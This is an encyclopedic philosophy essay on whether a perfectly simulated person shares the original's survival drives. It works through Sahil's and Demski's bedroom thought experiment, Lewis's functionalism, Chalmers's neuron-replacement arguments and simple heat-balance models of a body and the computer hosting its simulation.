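# Whether a perfect simulation of a mind shares the survival drives of the original

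## The thought experiment and what counts as a survival drive

Whether a perfect simulation of a mind would share the survival drives of the original is a question in the philosophy of mind. It grows out of an older dispute over whether having a mind depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts work together. If only the way they work together matters, a computer that reproduced it exactly would have a mind too. Survival drives are harder to judge than memory or arithmetic because when people eat, keep warm and avoid danger, they preserve the body that does these things. A simulated person would eat simulated food and lie under simulated blankets, but her existence would depend on a machine with its own power supply and cooling.

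In *Questioning Computationalism*, the AI researcher Abram Demski describes a thought experiment under the heading "room-temperature reference", which he credits to a collaborator he names only as Sahil. A woman lies in bed and adjusts the blanket, window and heating until she is comfortable. Without her knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans her, her room and perhaps the whole Earth down to the molecule, and simulates all of it on an alien computer. Like computers on Earth, this one stops working if it overheats, and the simulated woman would stop with it. The simulated woman doesn't know the computer exists. She cares about staying alive as much as the original does, so she keeps pulling up her simulated blanket and opening her simulated window.

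The temperature in the simulated person's room and the temperature of the alien computer both affect whether she survives, and they can change independently. Suppose the simulated night turns cold just as a cooling fan in the computer fails. She shivers, reaches for a second blanket and is soon warm, while the computer keeps getting hotter. Nothing in her room shows this, and nothing she could do there would cool the computer.

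Sahil concludes that the copy has lost touch with what keeps it running, because its thoughts about temperature are about the simulated room and not the machine. A commenter on the post concludes the opposite, that the copy has the same drive as the original, directed at simulated temperature, which plays the same role in the simulation as real temperature did in the bedroom. They agree about what happens in the thought experiment but disagree about what makes something a survival drive and which temperature such a drive would have to concern.

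### The terms of the dispute

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. A state's causal role is what typically causes it and what it causes, given the other states of the system. For example, a drop in skin temperature typically makes a person feel cold. If she wants to sleep and knows that the blanket is at her feet, feeling cold leads her to reach for the blanket. If she has just heard a burglar on the stairs and is lying as still as she can, it may not lead her to do anything. For a functionalist, any state that fits into a system in this way is a case of feeling cold, whether the system is made of nerve cells or silicon chips.

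Computational functionalism is the narrower view that carrying out the right computation is enough for the mental state. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues against this view and describes it as the hypothesis that experience "emerges entirely from abstract causal topology", meaning the bare pattern of what causes what. In the bedroom example, a functionalist could deny that the simulated person feels cold by holding that the causal role of feeling cold includes burning sugar in real muscle, which no program does. A computational functionalist must accept that the simulated person feels cold if the program carries out the right computation.

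Both sides also need to distinguish simulating a thing, which means modelling it, from realising it, which means being a genuine case of it. The simulated blanket warms nobody outside the simulation. But if the simulated person works out that her alarm will ring in six hours, then on the usual view a real subtraction has taken place, because a simulated calculation is a calculation. The answer therefore depends largely on whether a drive to survive is more like warmth or more like subtraction. Lerchner's subtitle states his view that AI can simulate consciousness but not "instantiate" it, his word for realising.

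The host computer is the physical machine that runs the simulation. Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity within the range in which an organism survives. A human body holds its core temperature near 37 °C. When the temperature falls, blood vessels in the skin narrow and muscles shiver, and pulling up a blanket serves the same end. A computer whose fan speeds up as its chips warm does something similar, and Sahil remarks, in a note on the dialogue that makes up most of the post, that graphics processors do have homeostasis. But he thinks the simulated case lacks a connection between the two kinds of regulation. The original person's brain sits inside the body that her blanket warms, so the same actions look after both, whereas the simulated person's blanket has nothing to do with cooling the host computer. Demski reports that Sahil prefers to call this a "failure of integration".

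Grain is the level of detail at which someone compares two systems to judge whether they function alike. At a coarse grain, a program that stores body temperature as a single number and pulls up the blanket when that number falls below a certain value might match the person in bed, because the blanket moves at the same moments. At a fine grain the two differ greatly, because temperature in a real body changes the speed of chemical reactions in every cell, and the program has no cells. Demski uses "coarse-grained functionalism" for the computational view and "fine-grained functionalism" for the newer position that low-level biology matters more to the mind than computationalists used to think.

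### Four senses of "survival drive"

"Survival drive" can mean at least four things, and the simulated person may share some of them with the original but not others.

The most modest kind of survival drive is a regulatory loop, a process that senses a vital quantity and corrects it. The person in bed has one for body temperature, and it keeps working after she falls asleep. Such a loop requires no thought; even bacteria regulate their internal chemistry. The simulation contains the whole loop. Simulated skin sends signals to a simulated brain, which makes simulated muscles shiver, and the simulated temperature rises. But the simulated person is not part of any loop that regulates the temperature of the host computer. If such a loop exists, it belongs to the machine or to the aliens.

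A desire to live is a state whose content is one's own continued existence. It can move people to do things that no feedback loop would produce, such as fitting a smoke alarm or giving up cigarettes. It can also occur without sensation. Someone who takes a tablet for high blood pressure every morning usually feels nothing wrong and is acting on what a doctor told her. Conversely, a patient near the end of a long illness may no longer want to live but still shiver in a draught. Unlike shivering, a desire has content, so we can ask what the simulated person wants to continue. It might be the simulated body under the blanket, or it might be whatever actually keeps her thinking, which would include the host computer.

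If the draught bothers him, that patient still has a felt urge, which is an experience such as cold, hunger or fear that moves one to act. Demski and Sahil discuss a condition in which people, from birth, can detect pain without feeling moved to avoid it. Demski writes that many of them die before adulthood. Presumably they can learn that burns are dangerous, and presumably they want to live, but this often fails to protect them. This suggests that knowledge and desire protect people poorly without the felt urge. A simulated person who found out about the host computer would therefore start at a disadvantage, because she would know that an overheating chip could end her but would not feel hot.

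The simulated person feels urges only if she is conscious. Someone who thinks no computer could be conscious can therefore accept that she has the full regulatory loop, including shivering, and still deny that she ever feels cold.

The fourth sense, a real stake, concerns a system's situation rather than its mind. A system has a real stake if it ceases to exist when its own activity fails to maintain it. A candle flame has one because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and when the heat drops too far the flame goes out. The flame doesn't sense or want anything, so a system can have a real stake without the other three.

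The simulated person can survive a freezing simulated night by covering herself. If she doesn't, her simulated heart stops, and the host computer goes on simulating the bedroom with her body in it. But if the host computer overheats, she ends whether or not she has kept warm. The 2025 paper *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* points out that the simulated environments of today's artificial agents leave out much of the physical world, and that people keep the hardware running through heavy investment and constant maintenance. Sahil's simulated world leaves out nothing that matters to the person in it, but she too depends on other people to maintain the hardware.

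Defenders of the copy tend to have the loop and the felt urge in mind. In the comment under Demski's post, for example, the simulated person would feel simulated cold, reach for the simulated blanket, and die within the simulation if the simulated temperature left its safe range. Sahil is talking about caring for what one physically depends on, which belongs with the desire to live and the real stake. This difference in meaning may explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain all of it, because people who agree on a sense can still disagree about whether the copy qualifies.

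### What "perfect" stipulates

Demski describes the simulation as perfect "for all practical purposes", and the word carries three assumptions. They do not all do the same job.

The simulation includes the person's body and surroundings as well as her brain. Otherwise, she would have no body for the blankets to warm and would notice at once that something was wrong.

The aliens' copy also matches every detail that matters. The scan goes down to the molecule, far beyond what engineers can now do for a whole body, and the story leaves the aliens to supply the resources. Demski points out that the resources needed are easy to underestimate. Software that faithfully imitates an old games console needs a considerably more powerful machine than the console. A person could therefore accept everything in the story about the aliens' copy and still doubt that anyone will ever build one. *Two flavors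 of computational functionalism* makes a similar distinction between a theoretical claim and a practical one. The theoretical claim is that simulating a brain with perfect physics, down to the atom, would cause the conscious experience of that brain. The practical claim is that a coarser simulation would be enough, run on an ordinary kind of computer small enough to fit on the surface of the Earth. Sahil's case is close to the theoretical claim, so we can infer little about rougher copies from a verdict on it.

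The phrase "every detail that matters" also leaves open which details matter, and people who disagree about how fine-grained the copy must be will answer differently. Copying down to the molecule avoids most of that disagreement by including nearly everything, but it cannot satisfy someone whose objection isn't about missing detail. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea that AI could be conscious, includes the claim that consciousness requires being part of a living system, whatever that implies about how the system is organised. If that claim is right, a simulation could match the body's organisation exactly and still not be conscious, because the host computer is not alive.

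Finally, nobody tells the simulated person where she is. Demski thinks this assumption matters more than it seems to, and he uses it to build a dilemma for computationalists. If the aliens tell her, she will start to act differently from the original, who has been told no such thing, and the simulation will no longer be perfect. If they don't tell her, they have changed what she physically depends on without giving her any way to look after it.

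The first half of this dilemma is weaker than the second. A copy can be faithful without experiencing the same events as the original, because a functionalist needs it only to respond to any given event as the original would have. That includes getting bad news from an alien. Demski himself expects the simulated person to cope. He suggests that her idea of brain temperature would split into one for the simulated brain, which she would use to choose how warm to keep her bedroom, and one for the processor, which she would use if somebody asked how warm to keep the room where the computer stands.

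People outside simulations can also be ignorant of what threatens their survival. A person might close her bedroom window to keep out the cold without knowing that a faulty heater is filling the room with carbon monoxide. She is controlling the temperature when the danger is the gas, and this may kill her, but nobody would say that she lacks a drive to survive. If the simulated person's position is worse than hers, ignorance alone can't explain why.

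### Simulating the brain alone

The case changes if the aliens copy only the brain. A brain regulates temperature through the skin, blood vessels and muscles. Without them, it gets no signals from the skin and cannot make the body shiver, so the regulatory loop is broken at both ends. The aliens could feed in invented signals. But a person who pulls up a real blanket gets warmer, and if the invented signals are to respond to her efforts in the same way, the aliens will end up simulating something very like a body and a room. If the signals do not respond, the regulatory loop is lost, though a desire to live might survive, perhaps with a feeling of cold that nothing she does will relieve.

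They might instead connect the simulated brain to a real body, lying in a real bed. Her blanket now warms living tissue, and when she thinks the room is cold, she is thinking about a real room. In the first three senses, she is much closer to the original than the fully simulated person, at least if a computer can have desires and feelings. Her relation to the host computer has hardly changed. The computer can still overheat while she lies comfortably in bed, which would leave the body without a working brain.

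Demski takes up a thought experiment, which he credits to Glymour and Pylyshyn, in which engineers build a tiny computer that simulates one neuron and then replace a person's neurons with such computers one at a time. Critics of the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for a mind, used it against him. They argued that replacing one neuron would surely not change what the person is conscious of, and that Searle could not say at any later step that consciousness had stopped. Demski instead asks about upkeep, such as whether the artificial neurons will respond to the same treatment as the old ones if the person falls ill, and what happens if doctors who know nothing about them put her in an MRI scanner.

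The answers depend on how closely the engineers copied her original neurons. Neurons that run on batteries get no energy from her food, and they may tolerate a fever that would have damaged the old ones or fail in a mild one. She then has a version of the simulated person's problem inside a real body, because the habits that used to protect her brain no longer do. The engineers could avoid this by making neurons that run on blood sugar and are damaged by the same fevers, but they would then have to reproduce a neuron's metabolism as well as its firing and rewiring. Demski thinks this would take tremendous advances in technology, if it is believable at all.

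## The case that the drives carry over with the causal roles

The commenter who disagrees with Sahil under *Questioning Computationalism* starts from a premise Sahil grants, that the simulation is exact. If it is, every simulated cell responds to simulated temperature as a real cell would to real temperature, so a chill in the simulated room puts the copy's brain into the state the original's brain would have entered. The commenter concludes that the copy feels cold and has a drive to survive. The commenter accepts that the copy's thoughts about temperature don't reach the host computer, but thinks this doesn't affect how cold the copy feels or what it does about the cold. A second reader agreed, writing that Sahil's argument "sounds dead".

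The comment assumes functionalism without defending it. The behaviour of the simulated cells shows at most that events in the simulation follow the same pattern as events in the bedroom. To conclude that the copy feels cold and wants to live, we also need the functionalist claim that this pattern is what makes a state the mental state it is. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, about a third accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. That made it the most popular answer, ahead of dualism at just over a fifth, but it was well short of a majority, so the assumption needs an argument.

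### Defining a state by what it does

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, argues for the premise from the meanings of mental words, starting with an example. A detective announces to a group that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Nobody has heard these names before, but everyone follows the story, because "X" means only "whoever did the things the story says X did". The detective could have begun with "There are three people such that" instead of using the names, without losing any information. Philosophers call this version the Ramsey sentence of the story. If the story is S(X, Y, Z), its Ramsey sentence is ∃x∃y∃z S(x, y, z).

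Suppose the listeners then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things and that no other three people did. They must conclude that X is Plum. This follows from what "X" meant and what Plum did, so they don't need to adopt it as a convenient hypothesis.

Lewis proposes that words such as "pain" work in the same way. The story in this case consists of the platitudes that everybody knows about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. A tiny part of it, for the person in bed, might go like this:

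*There are three states such that cold skin usually causes the first; light from a nearby blanket, falling on the eyes, usually causes the second; the first usually causes the third; and the second and third together usually cause the arm to reach for the blanket.*

Feeling cold is the first state, believing that a blanket is within reach is the second, and wanting to be warmer is the third. The sentence defines all three at once without using any mental words, so it isn't circular. A serious version would be much longer. It would also have to work even if some of the platitudes were false, so Lewis requires only that most of them hold.

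The definition leaves open what the states consist of. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, says that the state playing a given role could turn out to be nerve activity, a pattern of currents in a silicon chip or even the motions of a vast collection of beer cans. He thinks science has already shown that in human beings it is nerve activity, but that other states might play the same roles, or near enough, in space aliens or artificial intelligences. On this account, "feeling cold" could correctly name both a pattern of nerve activity in the original and a state of the host computer in her copy.

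The definition of feeling cold mentions skin and blankets, but the simulated person has only simulated ones. Read strictly, the definition requires a state that cold skin usually causes, so none of her states qualifies.

The commenter can avoid this by defining temperature and blankets by their roles as well. The definition would then begin "There are a quantity, a covering and three states such that", and simulated temperature would be the quantity. Lewis allows something similar for colours. He thinks we might correctly define red and the sensation of red together, with red as what typically causes the sensation and the sensation as what red things typically cause. But temperature is a less promising candidate than colour, because physicists define it without mentioning sensations. Somebody who insists on the physicists' definition could accept everything Lewis says about the mind and still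 deny that the copy feels cold.

Lewis probably wouldn't have insisted on this. He discusses a brain in a bottle that exactly duplicates yours in its states and their typical causal roles, but has contact only with a computer that feeds it a virtual world. He thinks this brain must, in some good sense, believe what you believe. That is close to what the commenter needs, though the brain in the bottle is alive and the copy's is not.

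### The temperature loop in numbers

A simple model of the person in bed makes it easier to see what the simulation has to match. Let T be her body temperature and suppose that

C dT/dt = M + g·max(0, 37 − T) − k(T − A).

The left-hand side is the rate at which her body stores heat, where C is the heat needed to warm it by one degree. M is the heat she produces at rest. The term with g is shivering, which adds g watts for each degree she is below 37 °C and nothing when she is above it. The last term is the heat she loses to the room, which is k watts for each degree between her temperature and the room's temperature, A. The example values are M = 100 W, k = 10 W/°C and A = 20 °C.

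Her temperature settles where the heat she produces equals the heat she loses. If she cannot shiver (g = 0), she produces only 100 W, which is what she loses when she is 10 degrees warmer than the room. She settles at 30 °C, which is dangerous hypothermia. If she can shiver, with g = 200 W/°C, she settles at about 36.7 °C, where shivering supplies about another 67 W. A blanket slows heat loss, cutting k to 6 W/°C.

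| | Heat from shivering | Temperature she settles at |
|---|---|---|
| No shivering, no blanket | 0 W | 30.0 °C |
| Shivering, no blanket | 67 W | 36.7 °C |
| Blanket, no shivering | 0 W | 36.7 °C |
| Shivering and blanket | 2 W | 37.0 °C |

With these numbers, the blanket alone does as much for her as shivering alone, and with both she hardly needs to shiver. Shivering is automatic and the equation describes it fully, but it leaves out whatever makes her change k by reaching for the blanket. That involves feeling cold, believing that the blanket is there and wanting to be warmer, which are the states that Lewis's method defines.

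### The same loop in a program

To simulate the model, a programmer first encodes the body's state as a number. Suppose the person being modeled has no blanket on and her temperature is 36.0 °C, so the program starts with 36.0. Her heat capacity, C, can be set at 240,000 joules per degree, which is about right for a 70 kg adult. The program calculates that she gains 100 W at rest and 200 W from shivering and loses 160 W to the room, for a surplus of 140 W. Over one minute that comes to 8,400 joules, enough to warm her by 0.035 °C, so the program replaces 36.0 with 36.035. The programmer then decodes the new number by reading it as a temperature. It is within about a thousandth of a degree of the temperature the body in the model would have reached after a minute, and shorter steps would bring it closer.

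A simulation of the body is perfect if it always gives the same later state that the body itself reaches. To get that state from the simulation, we encode the body's present state, run the program and decode the result.

"Always" has to include situations that never arise. A recording of last night's temperatures would match last night, but it would give the same numbers if somebody opened the window, whereas the program's numbers would change. If the room falls to 10 °C and she has no blanket, both the body in the model and the number in the program settle at about 36.2.

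*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives a general account of what such a match involves. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt in a headache.) A functional organisation consists of components, the possible states of each, and rules that fix the outputs and how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs. A physical system realises the organisation if we can divide it into parts whose causal relations match the rules. The one-number program above at best realises the organisation of a very crude model, which has no beliefs and no skin. The aliens' program would have to realise an organisation that includes every molecule in the bedroom.

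Some critics deny that the variables in a program truly cause anything. If they are right, the simulation fails Chalmers's test however good its predictions are. If it passes, a functionalist can regard the host computer much as we regard the chemistry of our nerves. The defender of computationalism in the dialogue in *Questioning Computationalism* compares the hardware to the sodium ions that cross our nerve membranes. The ions are not alive and people rarely think about them, but people still have minds and look after themselves.

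### From playing the role to feeling cold

Lewis's view leaves no room for accepting all this while denying that the copy feels anything. In the text printed with his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, he says that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels. If he is right about pain, the same should be true of cold. But this will not persuade people who deny that a definition in terms of causes and effects can capture the feeling.

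Chalmers accepts that we can coherently imagine a being organised exactly like a person but without experience, but he argues that the laws of nature rule such beings out, much as they rule out perpetual motion. Under his principle of organisational invariance, if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain has exactly the same kind of experiences. The grain is fine enough if it determines all the ways the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably enough for a brain. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a person's sleeping duplicate doesn't share her waking experiences.

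Chalmers argues for the principle by supposing that it is false. A robot with silicon chips for neurons then has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience. He imagines surgeons turning the person into the robot by replacing her neurons with chips, a few at a time. Each chip takes in the electrical and chemical signals that the replaced neuron would have received and sends out the signals that it would have sent. She has rich experiences at the start and none at the end, so her experience either vanishes at a single step or fades.

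If her consciousness vanishes at a single step, one neuron makes the difference between a full field of experience and nothing, and surgeons could turn it on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

If experience fades as chips replace neurons, someone partway through the series has only faint experience. Chalmers imagines such a person, Joe, at a basketball game. Where an ordinary spectator sees bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe sees pale pink and murky brown, and where the spectator has a throbbing headache, Joe has a slight twinge. But Joe's brain has the organisation of an ordinary brain, so he talks about the vivid uniforms and the awful headache and believes what he says. He is conscious and reasons well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers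 thinks it much more likely that no such person could exist. If so, experience doesn't fade as the chips go in, and the robot at the end of the series is conscious.

On a cold night, the woman in the bedroom would be in Joe's position if the surgeons had replaced half of her neurons. She would say that she was freezing, sincerely believe it, and get up to fetch a second blanket, but she would feel only a slight coolness.

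Chalmers also considers Searle's description of the middle cases. Searle imagined a patient who knows he is going blind but hears his own voice say, beyond his control, that he can see a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not have gained this knowledge, because a new belief requires some difference in the brain's processes, even one that never affects behaviour, and the replacement leaves every process as it was. This seems right, unless beliefs can change independently of the brain.

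The fading argument leaves open whether the robot's experiences are like ours. It might see blue where we see red, or feel warmth where we feel cold. Chalmers answers with a second thought experiment. If a person and the robot differ this much, then somewhere in the series there are two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could build the silicon circuit that makes the difference, install it in the person's head as a backup and fit a switch. Each flip would change how the apple in front of her looks, from red to blue or back. She wouldn't notice even if she were staring at it, because her organisation would be the same as it would have been without the flip. Chalmers calls these dancing qualia and finds them even harder to believe in than Joe. He adds that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to all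 of us now, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same jobs.

Chalmers admits that the switch cannot test everything. Nobody could swap circuits between two brains that run at very different speeds, and flipping a switch doesn't change a person's past. Both limits matter for the aliens' copy, which may run at any speed and has existed only since the scan. He replies that the surgeons could use a slowed-down or speeded-up version of the robot, which leaves only the odd possibility that speed alone changes how things feel. A difference in the past would matter only if the past could affect present experience without having left any trace in the present brain. These answers are reasonable, but they rest on judgments about what seems arbitrary, not on experiments.

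The robot also has a separate chip for each neuron, while the computer running the simulation may use one processor to handle millions of simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers connects the two cases through a further series of replacements. He imagines tiny people taking over the work of the neurons, then each doing the work of several and keeping written records of every component's state, until one person does everything. Any experiences would belong to the whole system and not to that person. Chalmers thinks the argument about intermediate cases applies at every stage of this series. The case that the copy shares the original's drives depends on this step, which is less secure than the replacement of neurons by chips. It is fairly clear that one chip affects another by sending it a signal, but much less clear that one written record affects another when a person reads the first and alters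 the second.

### Slippery slopes and begged questions

The neuron-replacement argument can look like the old fallacy about a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap, so by repeating the step we can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. The version that Demski reports in *Questioning Computationalism* comes close to this, because it reasons that if replacing one neuron is harmless, replacing them all is too.

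The heap paradox depends on ignoring the vague cases between a heap and a single grain, whereas Chalmers accepts that consciousness might fade through any number of intermediate cases. He objects that a person in one of them would be rational yet hopelessly wrong about her own experience, which would be just as strange without a series of replacements leading up to her.

A more serious complaint is that the argument begs the question. *Does consciousness require biology?* summarises a paper in which the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the computations in a brain from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. He argues that many theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that consciousness requires the mechanisms too. Someone who takes this possibility seriously should expect a person like Joe rather than find him absurd. The chips preserve the computations, and so everything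 he says and believes about his headache, but the loss of the biological mechanisms removes the headache itself. Denying that Joe could exist therefore assumes that experience goes with computation, which is what Chalmers set out to show.

But Chalmers assumes only the weaker claim that conscious people whose reasoning is intact can generally tell what they are experiencing. Followers of Block presumably believe this too, or they would have no reason to trust what anyone says about a headache. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. He also doesn't claim to have proved the principle. Opponents can accept that Joe is possible, and he aims to show what they would have to give up by doing so.

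This shows that the argument isn't circular, but the complaint still has some force. Everyone whose reports we have had reason to trust has a biological brain. Our confidence that people can tell what they are experiencing therefore comes from cases in which Block's mechanisms are present, and it is a weak guide to cases in which they are half gone. Carrying out the operation and asking the patient wouldn't help either. Chalmers predicts that he would report no change and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But a patient with the same organisation would report no change whether or not her experience had faded, so we couldn't tell from her report whether it had.

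Other critics doubt that any chip could match a living neuron. If they are right, there are no silicon duplicates for the principle to apply to, but the principle could still be true.

### Which survival drives the copy keeps

The regulatory loop is the easiest of the four to defend. It requires neither feeling nor beliefs, so the doubts about Joe don't affect it. If simulated temperature and simulated shivering have the right causal relations, the copy has a loop that keeps her simulated temperature near 37°C, just as the original has one that regulates her body temperature.

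The desire to live carries over too, if Lewis is right that such states are defined by their roles. The copy's desire makes her fit simulated smoke alarms and take simulated tablets, and it combines with her beliefs as the original's does. It is harder to say what the desire is for. Lewis holds that some of the content of a belief or desire depends on which things a person has been in contact with, and some doesn't. He thinks the brain in the bottle shares only the second sort with its double. By the same reasoning, the copy wants to go on living in the same sense as the original, but the two desires may not concern the same body or the same kind of danger.

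However, her desire to live could also lead her to protect herself from threats outside the simulation. Another commenter on *Questioning Computationalism* expects that many copies of them already exist in simulations, and says that they and their copies defend themselves by working out who might be running the simulations and trying to be interesting or helpful to those people. If the original would think this way, so would her copy, who would be right about being in a simulation. Most people never consider that they might be simulated, so their copies' desire to live would not lead them to protect the host computer.

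The arguments that the copy has felt urges are more open to dispute. Defenders can follow Lewis and say that a state with the role of feeling cold is a feeling, or they can rely on organisational invariance. Chalmers's arguments make it harder to deny that she feels cold, because anyone who denies it must accept that there could be people like Joe or explain why there couldn't. But these arguments don't settle the matter, and defenders must also assume that a single computer running a program has the right organisation.

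Causal roles do the least to guarantee the real stake. In the bedroom, if T falls too far, the brain stops working, and so do the shivering and reaching for blankets that kept T up. The simulation reproduces this, because a low enough simulated temperature stops the simulated brain. In that respect, the copy's efforts matter to the copy's survival as much as the original's efforts matter to hers. But the temperature of the host computer doesn't appear in the equation for T, so a program can match the loop exactly while the copy still depends on a machine that the loop does nothing to cool.

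## The case that the simulated person looks after the wrong temperature

Sahil accepts that the simulated person shivers, reaches for blankets and wants to go on living. He objects that none of this protects the computer she depends on, and he traces the problem to what philosophers call multiple realisability. The same program can run on many different machines, so a programmer can write it without knowing what the machine is made of or how hot it gets. This makes computation useful, but as *Questioning Computationalism* reports his view, it also "cuts the ties" between a computation and the machine that runs it. He therefore thinks computation is a poor tool for understanding how a mind looks after what it physically depends on.

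A spreadsheet gives the same total whether the laptop's processor is at 40 °C or 80 °C, and if the total changed with the heat, we would consider the laptop faulty. In the post's dialogue, the critic of computationalism says that software is independent of temperature in this way only because engineers carefully insulate the hardware from the world. A person adding up the same figures with a fever of 40 °C would probably get the total wrong, but she would also feel terrible and go to bed, which her brain needs.

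In *What, if not agency?* (2025), a longer account of Sahil's ideas, Demski describes how a person's cells, the person herself and other people all help look after her body. Immune cells attack an infection while it is too small to notice. If it grows, the person notices and treats it, and if that fails, her family or a doctor may step in. A simulation of the whole Earth would include all of this. But when dust clogs the host computer's fan, no simulated cell responds, the simulated person feels nothing and her doctor finds nothing wrong, so any help has to come from the aliens.

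In his notes on the dialogue, Sahil endorses its contrast between the tight integration of living things and the separate layers of a machine. He is less happy with its talk of levels, and he thinks it makes too much of what is "real", since everything is in reality, even simulations. He is interested in how far a being's knowledge and care can reach, and he thinks the simulated person's care does not extend to the computer running the simulation. Insisting that simulated temperature is as real as any other therefore doesn't answer his argument.

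Integration also helps to explain why the simulated person is worse off than the woman whose faulty heater is filling her bedroom with carbon monoxide. Neither knows about the threat, but the gas acts on the woman's brain and may give her a headache bad enough to send her outdoors. Nothing that happens to the simulated person's host computer, including overheating, changes how she feels until the computer fails.

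### Adding the host computer to the temperature loop

In the equation for the temperature loop, T was the person's body temperature, which for the copy is a simulated temperature. The host computer needs a second equation. Let H be its temperature, and suppose that

B dH/dt = P − h(H − R).

B is the heat needed to warm the computer by one degree. P is the power it draws, all of which becomes heat, and R is the room temperature. The cooling system removes h watts for each degree that the computer's temperature, H, is above R. The example values are B = 20,000 J/°C, P = 400 W, R = 20 °C and h = 10 W/°C, and the computer fails at 100 °C. (The aliens' computer would surely need far more power, but this doesn't affect the argument.) H settles at 60 °C, because the cooling removes 400 W when the computer is 40 degrees warmer than the room.

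Suppose dust partly blocks the fan, so that h drops to 5.1 W/°C. H climbs to about 98 °C. The simulated person's temperature doesn't change, because H isn't in the equation for T. None of her simulated nerves responds to H, so she does exactly what she would have done at 60 °C. If h drops to 4 W/°C instead, H rises toward 120 °C and passes the failure point after about an hour and a half.

| Cooling (h) | Host temperature (H) | Simulated temperature (T) | What she does |
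|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W/°C | 60 °C | 37.0 °C | Lies under her blanket |
| 5.1 W/°C | 98 °C | 37.0 °C | Lies under her blanket |
| 4 W/°C | Reaches 100 °C after 92 minutes | 37.0 °C until the computer fails | Lies under her blanket until the computer fails |

She shivers harder with every degree that T falls below 37 °C, but she doesn't respond to a rise in H at any point.

Many real computers slow down when they get too hot, but she wouldn't notice, because her thoughts and her bedside clock would slow down together. She might even be heating the computer without knowing it. If simulating a shivering body takes more calculation than simulating a resting one, P rises when she shivers, so protecting herself from the simulated cold would increase the danger of the computer overheating.

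This argument doesn't depend on whether she is conscious or how much she wants to live. The commenter who defends the copy is right that copying her doesn't change how warm or cold she feels, but Sahil's complaint is that this feeling stays the same.

### The dilemma about telling her

*What, if not agency?* sets out the argument that Sahil is attacking. It holds that a person's beliefs and desires depend only on the computation her brain is running, and that a computer could run that computation and so have the same beliefs and desires. Sahil replies that believing or wanting something includes being able to refer to it, and that copying a person onto a computer disturbs her references, especially those to whatever her mind runs on.

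This disturbance creates Demski's dilemma. The simulated person cannot look after the host computer unless the aliens tell her about it, but once they do, she stops behaving like the original. One reply is that a faithful copy only needs to respond to the news as the original would have. This supports the claim that the two have the same kind of mind, but it doesn't show that a mind can look after itself equally well whatever it runs on, which some defenders of computationalism seem to assume. Demski agrees with Sahil this far, and calls the problem "a technical flaw in some computationalist arguments".

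The same dilemma applies to the woman whose neurons engineers replaced with tiny computers. Suppose nobody has told her about the replacement, and she goes to hospital for an MRI scan. A radiographer asks whether she has any electronic implants. She says no, as she would have with her old neurons, but now she is wrong, and the scanner's magnetic field may damage the devices she thinks with. If the engineers had told her, she would have said yes and been safer, but she would no longer have been behaving like the woman with living neurons.

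Demski points out that the usual claim about this case, that replacing her neurons clearly doesn't change her awareness, also depends on nobody telling her about the replacement. If she learns that her brain is full of electronics, she is aware of at least one thing that the original is not.

Hospitals already deal with a milder version of this problem. Many people with pacemakers carry a card with details of the device and show it before a scan. The card does a lot to keep the patient safe, though it doesn't make the pacemaker part of the body's own defences.

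### "You can just tell sim-me"

Demski gives much the same answer about the simulated person, whom he imagines as a copy of himself. If she doesn't know that the computer's temperature matters, somebody can tell her. She also needs a way to read H and change it, so the aliens could put a gauge and a dial on her bedroom wall. If she sees the gauge pass 80 °C while the fan is failing, she has nearly an hour to turn the dial, which restores the cooling and brings H back towards 60 °C. She is then part of a loop that regulates the host computer. The defender of computationalism in the dialogue has repairs of this sort in mind when he or she offers several times to add more sensors.

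Sahil expects this to be harder than Demski does, though he doesn't say it's impossible. He answers the suggestion of adding more sensors with "Sure, you could. But does it care?" He points out that people can now sense things at subatomic scales but don't try to preserve themselves at that scale. This example is weak, because swapping one atom for another of the same kind harms nobody. People often do respond to threats at that scale. Radiographers can't feel X-rays, for example, but they stand behind screens and wear badges that measure their exposure.

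His other arguments are better. Groundless' *Research*, a web page that lists Sahil's talks, summarises a conversation with Demski called "Sim-o-phone", about phoning a person in a simulation to tell her where she is. Sahil argues that she may not absorb the message, because of distraction, addiction and the pull of the world she already lives in. This is believable, since she has rent to pay and an alarm set for the morning, which compete with the gauge for her attention. Similarly, many patients who know that their blood pressure is dangerous stop taking their tablets. According to the summary, Demski remained unconvinced.

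Sahil and Demski have also argued about whether anyone could download kung fu. Sahil predicts that people who acquired the skill without the work of integrating it would have sudden kung-fu seizures or make movements that felt disconnected from them. The critic in the dialogue similarly argues that engineers could feed a stream of data into a person's inner ear, but she couldn't make much use of it. Demski replies that people rarely need a new sense, because they can translate what they cannot perceive into something they can. An infrared camera turns invisible light into visible colours, and the gauge would make H perceptible in the same way.

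The aliens could also connect H to her simulated skin, so that she felt hot whenever the computer was hot, and connect her bedroom window to its fan. She would then protect the computer by doing what she has always done. But her room would no longer behave like the original's, so the aliens would give up the perfect simulation to get integration. They would also be doing the integration themselves. The critic in the dialogue calls it "passing the buck" to do this work in advance and then claim that no integration was necessary.

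### Built-in and reasoned self-preservation

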